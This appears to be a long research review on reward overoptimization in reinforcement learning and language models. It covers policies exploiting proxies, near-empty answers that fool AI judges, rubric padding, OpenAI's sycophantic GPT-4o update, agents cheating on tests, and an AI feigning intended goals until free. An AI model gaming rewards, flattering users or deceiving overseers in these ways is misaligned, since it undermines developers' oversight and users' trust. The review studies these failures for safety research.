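The clearest sudden change occurs in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favors short commutes, but the proxy reward is based on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never slowed down.

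Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 meters per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 and the average speed rises to 28.6. Over a distance of 3 kilometers, merging gives every car a commute of 120 seconds. If the car on the ramp instead waits half an hour before driving on, the average commute is 186 seconds. The proxy reward, average speed, still improves because a stopped car counts no more than any other.

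The change was probably abrupt because a compromise between merging and stopping would score badly. A car that merges very slowly holds up the highway and may score worse than one that merges normally or one that doesn't merge at all, so policies would tend to settle on one of those two strategies. The experiment doesn't show why only the larger networks learned to stop.

This sudden change differs from a steep fall on a graph of gold reward against KL divergence. Each network was a separate policy, so the result doesn't show that one policy's true reward would collapse during training. The proxy also had a single large flaw that a policy could exploit whenever a car needed to merge, whereas a learned reward model may have many smaller errors that take effect at different times. The experiment shows that optimizing a proxy can produce sudden changes, but not that optimizing a learned reward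 model does.

Overoptimization can happen even when the proxy isn't obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and again at the highest proxy reward. Average speed in the merging task was the only proxy with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even this correlation was positive when the cars drove much as people do.

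### How much was lost

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the loss in three of these tasks and in RLHF, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward. They compared each optimized policy with a base policy, such as a model of human driving. The last column below is the loss from optimizing without a penalty divided by the gain from the best penalty they tried.

| Task | Base policy | Optimized without a penalty | Optimized with the best penalty | Loss divided by gain |
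|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | 49 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | 9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | 21 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 13 |

The traffic loss is so large partly because a car can wait on the ramp indefinitely. By this rough measure, the loss in RLHF is within the range of the simulated tasks. The ratios are large partly because the gains were small, but they show that failures in language models aren't always mild. Wang and colleagues write that failures of large models rarely look like total collapse. That may be because developers use penalties or stop early.

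### Detecting a change in advance

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could spot a harmful policy without knowing its true reward. Their detectors start with a trusted policy, usually a small network that people have checked. As a new policy runs, the detectors repeatedly compare the actions it might take with those the trusted policy might take in the same situation, and a large difference is a warning sign.

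Pan and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. A detector based on the average difference scored 89 percent on a traffic bottleneck but only 53 to 55 percent (depending on the formula) on the policies trained for average speed at the merge. A detector based on the range of differences scored 88 percent on the pandemic task but 57 percent when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks.

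These scores are imprecise, since the pandemic result rests on only 13 policies. The test was also easier than real use because Pan and colleagues left out policies they considered ambiguous. The detectors can only assess a policy after it is trained, so they can flag a bad policy before deployment but can't predict the network size at which behavior will change.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, made predictions before training. They trained language models on programming problems with known loopholes, one of which let a model write the tests that graded its program. Their simulator tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem, exploit the loophole or do neither. It learns how a reward for one answer changes these probabilities, including those for other problems.

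A simulator fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted when a model with 4 billion would exploit the loophole in at least half of its answers. For eight new training set-ups, the predicted median step was off by 11 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. A model that exploited the loophole more often before training didn't necessarily reach the 50 percent level sooner, so checking the initial model would not have been enough to predict the timing.

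A developer can use the simulator to anticipate a loophole only if the loophole appears in earlier runs and there is a way to recognize it. Training only smaller networks would not have revealed the problem with the cars on the ramp, because the cars those networks controlled merged normally.

### Learned rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an earlier experiment with learned proxies, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program chose between the clips using the real game score, so the choices involved no human disagreement. The reward model normally kept learning from new clips as the agent played.

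Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each of nine games, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As the agent learned to exploit the reward model in these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply and the real score fell sharply. Agents trained with continuing feedback had averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points in them. Ibarz and colleagues plot the falls without giving figures and show one run per game, so it's hard to say how typical the speed of the falls was.

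They suggest that the timing of rewards made some games exploitable. The reward models matched the real score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. For example, if a reward model rewards the agent for approaching a treasure, just before the game awards any points, the agent could approach it over and over without picking it up. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another, so a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in the same way it loses to one worth 100.

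Lasting exploitation occurred only with frozen reward models. With continuing feedback, scores sometimes fell for a while, but annotators could mark an exploit as bad once it became common. Continuing feedback didn't help when the annotators were teaching the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from letting the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart.

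Other researchers have found similar failures with learned rewards. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that some learned rewards can't train a new policy from scratch, even when the policy trained alongside them did well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that optimizing reward models that had learned the wrong features drove policies toward situations unlike the training data. In those situations, the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. This fits the description of extremal Goodhart.

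Some repaired proxies have been more robust. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that adds a learned correction to a flawed proxy. The corrected proxies mostly still worked when the researchers trained new policies on them or trained for longer, and in the pandemic task longer training improved the result. The researchers still recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

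### Why the true reward turns down

The Atari results show that a learned reward can fail badly, but the true reward can also rise and then fall when the proxy isn't learned and makes no unusual errors. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. They generated small tasks with random true rewards and made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, and small falls were much more common than large ones. The percentage depends on how they generated the tasks and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens with reward models.

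Their explanation is geometric. A policy's total reward depends on how often it takes each action in each situation, and these frequencies have limits. Away from the limits, the change that raises the proxy fastest also raises the true reward if the two rewards point in broadly similar directions. When the policy reaches a limit, it has to change direction to keep raising the proxy, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

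Suppose a policy does something useful with frequency y, which can't exceed 1, and something wasteful with frequency x, which can't exceed 2. The true reward is 2y − x, but the proxy is mistakenly set to 2y + x. Starting from zero, the policy raises the proxy fastest by increasing y twice as fast as x. When y reaches 1, x is 0.5 and the true reward is 1.5. The policy can now raise the proxy only by increasing x, so the true reward falls steadily, reaching zero when x reaches 2.

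The true reward turns sharply in this example, but it doesn't jump, because the frequencies change continuously. A sudden drop like the one in the merging task needs something more, such as an abrupt switch between strategies.

Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to derive a stopping rule. It tracks how much the proxy reward gains for each unit of change in the frequencies. If θ is the largest plausible angle between the two rewards, viewed as vectors, optimization should stop when

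gain in proxy reward per unit of change < sin(θ) × the fastest possible gain

In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees and the fastest possible gain is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The gain is 2.24 until y reaches its limit and 1 afterwards, so the rule stops exactly at the peak.

But the rule stops early enough to prevent a fall for every true reward within the angle, even those that would have kept rising. If the true reward had been 2y + 0.5x, stopping at the same point would give 2.25, when continuing would have given 3. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of task. The guarantee also holds only if the real angle is within the assumed limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expensive judgments, such as experts' ratings. They recommend the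 rule mainly when avoiding a decline is essential.

### Why stronger optimizers do more damage in some experiments

In the simulated tasks, larger networks often did more damage to the true score, while Gao and colleagues found almost no effect of policy size in language models. Later evidence on language models is mixed. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the largest policy trained by a reasoning judge declined earliest, though they say the result doesn't identify a mechanism. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but more capable models did better on the hidden ones. The gap was therefore smaller for more capable models, though it never disappeared.

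The range of model sizes may explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues' policies differed in size by a factor of five, while Pan and colleagues' networks differed by a factor of at least 100. Their trusted policy for the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. Even Gao and colleagues' smaller language model may have been well above any comparable threshold. If so, optimizing much smaller language models against the same reward model should reveal a threshold.

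Larger networks in the simulations may also have moved farther from their starting behavior. Pan and colleagues compared policies by size, rather than at the same KL divergence as Gao and colleagues did. One could check this by training traffic networks of every size to imitate the same human drivers, then optimizing them and plotting true reward against KL divergence. If the curves coincided, network size would matter only because it affects how far a policy moves.

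The kind of proxy is another possible cause. A researcher could train a reward model on comparisons labeled by actual commute time, then repeat the merging experiment with the same networks. If the sudden drop disappeared, the large flaw in the hand-written proxy would be the likely cause. If it remained, learned reward models could produce phase transitions too.

The number of steps in a task might also matter, since small differences in behavior can compound. Karwowski and colleagues found larger falls when policies gave more weight to future rewards, but this weighting explained only about half a percent of the variation. Repeating the traffic or glucose task with shorter episodes would test this more directly.

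Greater ability can help a policy both do the intended task and exploit the proxy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes language models that stopped exploiting a loophole in programming tasks, solved problems properly for a while, and then went back to exploiting it. With easier problems, one model kept solving them properly, but another that solved fewer of them still returned to the loophole. Limiting how many correct answers counted in each training update made both models return to it sooner. A stronger model may therefore exploit a proxy less when the task itself is difficult for weaker models, and more when the exploit is the difficult part. An experiment could test this by varying the difficulty of the task and the exploit separately.

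## Large training runs and AI judges

Companies that train large language models usually describe overoptimization to explain a design choice or a failed release, and seldom set out to measure it. Their accounts therefore contain far fewer measurements than the experiments do, though they cover larger models.

### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper in *Nature* by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning. DeepSeek used a program to compare the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran its code for programming problems against test cases. The company did not use neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot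 of computing power and complicated training.

The rule-based reward stayed useful through a long training run. Over 10,400 steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Reinforcement-learning researcher Emma Jordan says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that human reading preferences suit reward-based training less well because they are subjective. Checkable answers are still a proxy, though. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish careful reasoning from a lucky guess with a made-up explanation.

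No simple rule can score advice or an essay, so DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. To guard against known biases, DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times with the responses in random order, kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset.

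The policy still exploited the reward model. In one run of about 700 steps, the reward rose while performance on competition programming problems from Codeforces fell. The axes of DeepSeek's plot run from 3 to 5 for the reward and from 28 to 36 percent for the success rate on a single attempt, so the success rate fell by about 8 percentage points at most. For the released model, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage, and wrote that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 26 times as long as those 400 steps.

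Codeforces performance is an imperfect gold reward for this run. The reward model was trained to score helpfulness using questions that didn't call for reasoning, and training a policy on such questions could make it worse at programming even if every reward were accurate. DeepSeek attributes the decline to biases in the reward model, which is plausible. People could test this by comparing answers to general questions from different points in the run. If the later answers were better, the policy would have traded programming ability for helpfulness.

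People still seem to have liked DeepSeek-R1's answers, even though its training made only limited use of the reward model. In Chatbot Arena, users choose between answers from two anonymous models. On January 24, 2025, DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place in the Arena ranking that corrects for length and formatting. But the ranking can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the rest of the training.

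This decline is hard to compare with those in the experiments because DeepSeek plots it against training steps rather than KL divergence. The KL penalty also worked differently, because in its main runs DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved within each 400-step stretch, but not in total.

Developers also change settings during large runs, which can make a curve jump for reasons unrelated to the proxy. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the model's performance and response length both jumped. A single behavior can also change abruptly. The model hardly used the word "wait" early in training and used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, but its use spiked after step 8,000. The total count of words that signal reconsideration, such as "however"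 and "mistake", rose more gradually.

### Near-empty answers that an AI judge accepted

A rule that compares final answers can reject a correct answer that is worded in an unfamiliar way. Some developers therefore ask a language model to compare each response with a reference answer and output yes or no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered how badly this can fail when one of their own training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025).

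They trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, using a judge with 72 billion parameters from the same model family. The policy came to answer almost every question with a short, generic opener that announced a solution without giving one. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of the responses were the same opener, and the judge marked about 90 percent of all responses as correct.

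The collapse happened within one pass through the data, or at most about 234 batches of 128 questions. It was nearly as severe as possible, since a response that contains no answer can't be right. A KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 did not prevent it. Wang and colleagues observed that failures of large models rarely look like total collapse. This case is a clear exception, although anyone who read a few of the responses would have noticed the problem.

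A policy can collapse like this without moving unusually far in KL divergence. Suppose the initial policy gives the bare opener once in a million responses. A policy that gives it 94 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, is about 13 nats from the initial policy. If the initial rate is one in a thousand, the distance is only about 6 nats. Gao and colleagues found a smooth curve in their best-of-n experiment, which extended to 10 nats.

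Reinforcement learning can also make a steadily growing exploit look sudden. Suppose each batch raises the odds of an exploit by 10 percent, starting from one in a million. After 97 batches, the exploit makes up only about 1 percent of responses. It reaches 10 percent after 122 batches and 90 percent after 168. A developer who watched only average quality would see almost no change for the first hundred batches and then a collapse, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

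The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses did not indicate the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested many judges on questions from five benchmarks, using ten responses that contained no answer. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses. The table reports this agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, on average |
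|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| Repaired judge with 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than a smaller model in the same family did, but it accepted about five times as many empty responses. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, larger proxies were more robust to optimization. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself and compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the response. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 88 percent to zero on grade-school mathematics. On general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62 to 50 percent, and judges often need to see such questions to tell whether two answers mean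 the same thing.

Asking a judge to reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts did not work reliably. With this method, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate fell to 51 percent, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's rose to 40 percent. Five verdicts from one judge can share an error, as the reward models in an ensemble can.

More training data worked much better. The repaired judge was trained on 160,000 ordinary verdicts plus 20,000 examples in which the response was only an opening sentence and the correct verdict was no. Most of the improvement probably came from the ordinary verdicts, because an earlier judge trained on them alone accepted 1.1 percent of empty responses. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where they cut the acceptance rate from 11.5 to 2.9 percent.

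Fixed responses are an easier test than optimization, because a policy trained against the repaired judge can find its remaining errors. Blocking known exploits would not be enough either. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones similar to the known exploits and found more that worked on GPT-4o, including one that worked on half of the grade-school problems.

### Scoring against written rubrics

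Many open-ended questions have no reference answer. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and have an AI judge mark each criterion as passed or failed. With equal weights, as in *RubricArmor* (2026),

reward = number of criteria passed / total number of criteria

so a response that passes 7 of 10 criteria earns 0.7. The judge may pass a criterion that the response doesn't really meet, and the rubric may leave out something that people care about. Padding can exploit both errors. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), models learn to add filler that satisfies criteria about completeness without adding substance. If the filler wins one more criterion out of ten, the reward rises by 0.1, and a rubric that doesn't mention brevity imposes no cost.

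In the experiment on medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reference panel rejected a growing share of new credits. This shows a widening gap between proxy and gold reward, but quality did not necessarily fall. If a policy gains ten new credits and the panel rejects four, the policy still meets six more criteria than before. By the panel's standard, quality falls only if the policy loses more valid credits than it gains. A panel that checks only the listed criteria would also miss any damage to qualities the rubric omits.

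*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on a proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses, not on how far it deviates from the true reward overall. In best-of-n sampling with 64 draws, for example, there is a 96 percent chance that the winner comes from the top 5 percent by proxy reward, so the order of the other 95 percent hardly matters. Rubrics can fail to separate the best responses. Ten equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria allow only eleven different scores, and any two responses that pass all ten are tied.

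But a proxy also has to keep bad responses out of the top group. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run failed to do so, and ranking good answers perfectly would not have prevented this. A rubric reward has a maximum, so a policy that passes every criterion can gain no more reward. This limits the incentive to keep exploiting the judge, but the policy may already have reached the maximum with filler.

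*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy for reward hacking in this kind of training, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes another that uses a different kind of rubric.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was clearly more sycophantic than the one it replaced. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

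OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and chooses the weight of each. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favor agreeable responses.

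An invented example shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose an agreeable response scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on user ratings. If the ratings are weighted at 0.30, the frank response leads by 0.1 points in total. At 0.37, the agreeable response leads by 0.11. With a KL penalty strength of 0.1 and equal initial probabilities, the best policy gives the agreeable response 27 percent of the time in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

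OpenAI's tests before the release mostly missed the problem. Results on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

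The user trials were a poor check because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, and users, like paid raters, can approve of responses that aren't good for them.

OpenAI noticed the problem after the release, while monitoring user feedback and internal signals over two days. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

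The change seemed sudden to users, who saw only the old version and the new one. A gradual drift during training would have looked just as abrupt, so we can't infer much about the shape of the underlying curve from their experience. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published neither reward scores nor KL divergence, so more optimization might not have been the cause. In the invented example, the policy becomes more agreeable because the target changes, while the strength of the KL penalty stays the same.

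### Selective reporting

Outsiders know about the GPT-4o update mainly from what OpenAI chose to publish. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the company's first account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but in the longer account it examined only the one that went wrong. The others may or may not have had milder forms of the same problem.

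Published cases therefore can't show how often overoptimization happens in large training runs, since ten reported failures could come from twenty runs or from ten thousand. But they show that it can happen at commercial scale. Zhao and colleagues' run also shows that a language model can collapse quickly, much as some policies in the simulated tasks changed abruptly with network size.

Selection may also distort how sudden and severe the failures appear. A policy that stops answering questions is easy to notice and makes a striking paper, while a policy that becomes 2 percent less accurate may go unnoticed, which would make failures look more dramatic than they usually are. But a company may prefer not to publish a serious failure that it caught before release, which would make failures look milder.

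Even a complete set of reports would be hard to combine, because each developer measures quality differently. For example, a drop in a programming benchmark score and a surge in complaints about flattery have no common scale.

Testing many models on the same tasks avoids some of these problems. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents that cheat on coded tests exploit a different kind of proxy from a learned reward model, but the tracker provides an example of a real rate. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. To produce comparable figures for overoptimization,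 developers would have to track the same gold measure in every large training run and publish the results of the successful runs too.

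## What the gradual curves imply about catastrophic failure

Most of the measured curves decline gradually after their peak, although abrupt changes occurred in some simulated tasks and in one training run with an AI judge. People who expect advanced AI to fail catastrophically can cite the decline as evidence, while skeptics can cite how gradual it usually is. Others think neither observation matters much, because the experiments used systems too weak to fail in the way they worry about.

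### The fall as confirmation

Several writers had argued before 2020 that strong optimization of a proxy would lower the true value, and experimenters then saw this happen. Gao and colleagues say the effect accords with Goodhart's law, and they saw visually similar results on WebGPT's question-answering task. They hoped such measurements would help develop a theory that could be critical for avoiding dangerous misalignment in future systems. Maier, Maier and David go further and treat harmful overoptimization as the likely default.

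The prediction could have failed, because the gold reward would have kept rising if reward models made only independent, normally distributed errors. The fall is therefore evidence that they make a more harmful kind of error.

But a fall is much less than a catastrophe, so the argument for catastrophe needs a further step, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out in *An even deeper atheism*. A slightly wrong objective may agree well with the right one over a limited range of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the agreement breaks down. A very high score then provides no information about true value, so the highest-scoring option should be worth about as much as a random one. If a powerful AI is rearranging the physical world, a random option is a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

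For a language model, a random option is a string of random tokens, but even at 250 nats, the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' most optimized policy still conveyed the gist of the posts. The experiments support the claim that the agreement between the proxy and the true objective weakens, but they don't show it disappearing.

Carlsmith says that the argument is not conclusive, because it doesn't explain when and why two objectives stop agreeing. It also applies however small the difference between the objectives is, so two people with slightly different ideas of happiness would each find the other's ideal future almost worthless. If that seems wrong, something must limit the damage from small differences between people, and Carlsmith suggests that this could offer clues about AI systems too.

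### The gentleness as a reason for doubt

The case for doubt draws on arguments that predate the 2022 curves. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), published on August 31, about two months before Gao and colleagues' paper, lists possible gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. Grace expected that some of the gaps could be filled.

One gap concerns how closely an AI's values must match ours. People's values differ from one another, so leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people. The risk depends on how far an AI's values are from human values after training and on how large a difference is safe. Grace thinks the difference left by training may be small and notes that it shrinks with more data.

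Her analogy is with programs that learn to generate pictures of faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but these programs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, she thinks someone writing down human values from memory might forget that people get bored, whereas a system that learned from many examples would make smaller errors.

The measurements fit this view. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward, with no sign that a proxy must be nearly perfect to be useful. The decline was also slow enough for a developer with a good gold measure to stop near the peak. Grace expects users to have an incentive to hold back, since they won't want systems that pursue a goal so hard that the side effects outweigh the benefits. OpenAI had this incentive when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. Grace adds that the incentive is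 too weak when the side effects harm other people.

However, the curves only partly test her claim. Yudkowsky, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, imagined an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and predicted that the value an AI creates "falls off rapidly" as the specification mutates. That prediction is about how value changes with the size of the error under extreme optimization. An overoptimization curve keeps the proxy's error fixed and varies the amount of optimization. The experiments also varied the error by comparing proxies of different sizes, but only under moderate optimization.

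The best reply to Grace is that a proxy's error can be small on average but very large for some responses. If the proxy is within 0.1 of the true value for every possible response, then the response with the highest proxy reward has a true value at most 0.2 below that of the best response, however many responses are searched. The difference can reach 0.2 if the proxy overrates the chosen response by 0.1 and underrates the best one by 0.1. Training doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it reduces the average error on the responses in the data.

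Suppose a proxy is exactly right except on one response, which the initial policy produces once in a million tries. The response is worth −10, but the proxy scores it 10, higher than any other. The proxy's average error under the initial policy is only 0.00002. Yet a policy that always produces this response is just 13.8 nats from the initial policy, and if no response is worth less, no policy is worse. A dataset of 65,000 comparisons contains at most 130,000 responses, so it would have only about a 12 percent chance of including this one.

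The face analogy has the same weakness. A program that generates typical faces is like a policy before optimization. To test the effect of optimization, one would search for the image that a face detector scores highest, and that image may not look like a face.

Grace also describes an exception to her argument. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others. Its values could then be arbitrarily far from the intended ones, and neither more data nor a gentle curve would be reassuring.

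### Whether trained policies pursue reward

Many arguments for catastrophe involve an AI that seeks the highest possible reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such an AI.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The robot gets better at recognizing trash and carrying it. If it later discovers that the button causes these changes, it has no trained tendency to press the button, because its training never strengthened computations about the button. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

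Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. If the conditions did hold, learning would force a person to cross the world for cocaine, because it is so rewarding.

Training against a proxy does not necessarily find the worst policy that the proxy could reward. PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy writes during training. If a policy would write some disastrous exploit once in a trillion responses, the chance of it appearing among a million samples is about one in a million. But training can reach a rare response in stages, if each stage makes the next more likely. For example, a policy might first learn mild flattery, which makes extreme flattery more likely to appear in later samples.

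Turner concludes that any argument based on reward-seeking is "suspect until otherwise supported". A later addition to the essay limits its scope to one family of algorithms, which includes PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's argument also gives no protection under best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring response whatever the policy was trained to pursue.

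Language models raise another difficulty, which Turner said he had not yet tried to analyze. They are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so unlike the robot, they may start with thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

The fall in gold reward is compatible with Turner's argument, since a policy can learn to pad its summaries without having reward as its goal. But his argument makes a gentle curve less reassuring. If training doesn't give a policy the goal of maximizing reward, the policy may have some other goal, and a plot of proxy and gold reward on ordinary prompts might not reveal it.

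### Failures outside the tested range

Another view is that the experiments never reached the conditions under which anyone predicted a catastrophe. Gao and colleagues themselves considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they advised caution in extrapolating from their results. Steinhardt (2022) argues more generally in *More Is Different for AI* that machine-learning systems have changed in kind as they grew, and he therefore expects important failures that no existing system shows. Some might appear so quickly that people would have to prepare before seeing them.

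Marklund and colleagues take a similar view in the 2026 paper that contains their theorem on how much information a safe objective needs. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. In their model, though, catastrophe results from extraordinary competence, so one would expect weak agents to fail harmlessly. They warn that a safety method can appear to work in one study and still fail under harder conditions.

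The tested conditions were narrow. In most of the language-model experiments, each task ended after a single response, so the policy could not study the judge's reactions, acquire resources or hide anything. The reward model also read only the text, so a response earned no extra reward for its effects in the world. Marklund and colleagues are most worried about objectives that score outcomes, because these give a capable agent a reason to find strategies that its designers never considered. Companies now deploy agents that take many actions in a row, such as those Gray Swan tested for cheating, so the gap between the experiments and actual use has probably widened.

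This view risks excusing any result, because if the feared failure always lies just beyond the latest experiment, no experiment can count against it. Steinhardt avoids this problem because he also thinks that empirical findings generalize surprisingly far and that we can learn a lot about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones.

The view is testable only if its supporters name the ability that turns a gentle decline into a sharp one. If it is the ability to reason about the reward model, researchers could optimize two copies of a capable policy against the same reward model and tell only one of them how the reward model was trained. A steeper decline in the informed copy at the same KL divergence would support the view. If the two curves still matched as policies became more capable, supporters would have to name a different ability or become less confident.

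### How far a gentle curve should shift a belief

An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. Suppose someone gives a later sharp failure a 50 percent chance, and thinks gentle curves at the tested scale had a probability of 0.9 if sharp failure comes later and 0.95 if it never comes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so seeing the curves should lower that 50 percent to 48.6 percent. Someone with the same likelihoods who started at 10 percent would end at 9.5 percent.

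The curves matter more to someone who thought the sharp failure might already be visible in small systems. The numbers below are invented too.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of gentle curves | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp failure, already visible in small systems | 20% | 0.10 | 2.6% |
| Sharp failure, but only later | 30% | 0.90 | 35.3% |
| No sharp failure | 50% | 0.95 | 62.1% |

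This person's total belief in sharp failure drops substantially, from 50 to 38 percent. But their belief in a later failure rises, because the curves nearly rule out one of the alternatives.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.9, and the right figure depends on what would cause the failure. If failure requires a policy to plan against its judge, small policies will show nothing unusual and 0.9 is reasonable. If the cause is the general fragility of learned proxies, small systems should often show signs of it, so the figure should be lower. With 0.5 instead of 0.9, the estimated probability of a later failure would fall from 50 to 34 percent in the two-way comparison.

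Many gradual curves are not strong evidence against catastrophic failure if the experiments share the same limitation. If a gradual curve has a probability of 0.9 when the risk of catastrophic failure is real and 0.95 when it isn't, ten independent curves would lower a 50 percent belief in that risk to 37 percent. But if sharp failure requires planning, ten experiments on policies that can't plan will all miss it for the same reason, and the tenth will add almost nothing to the first.

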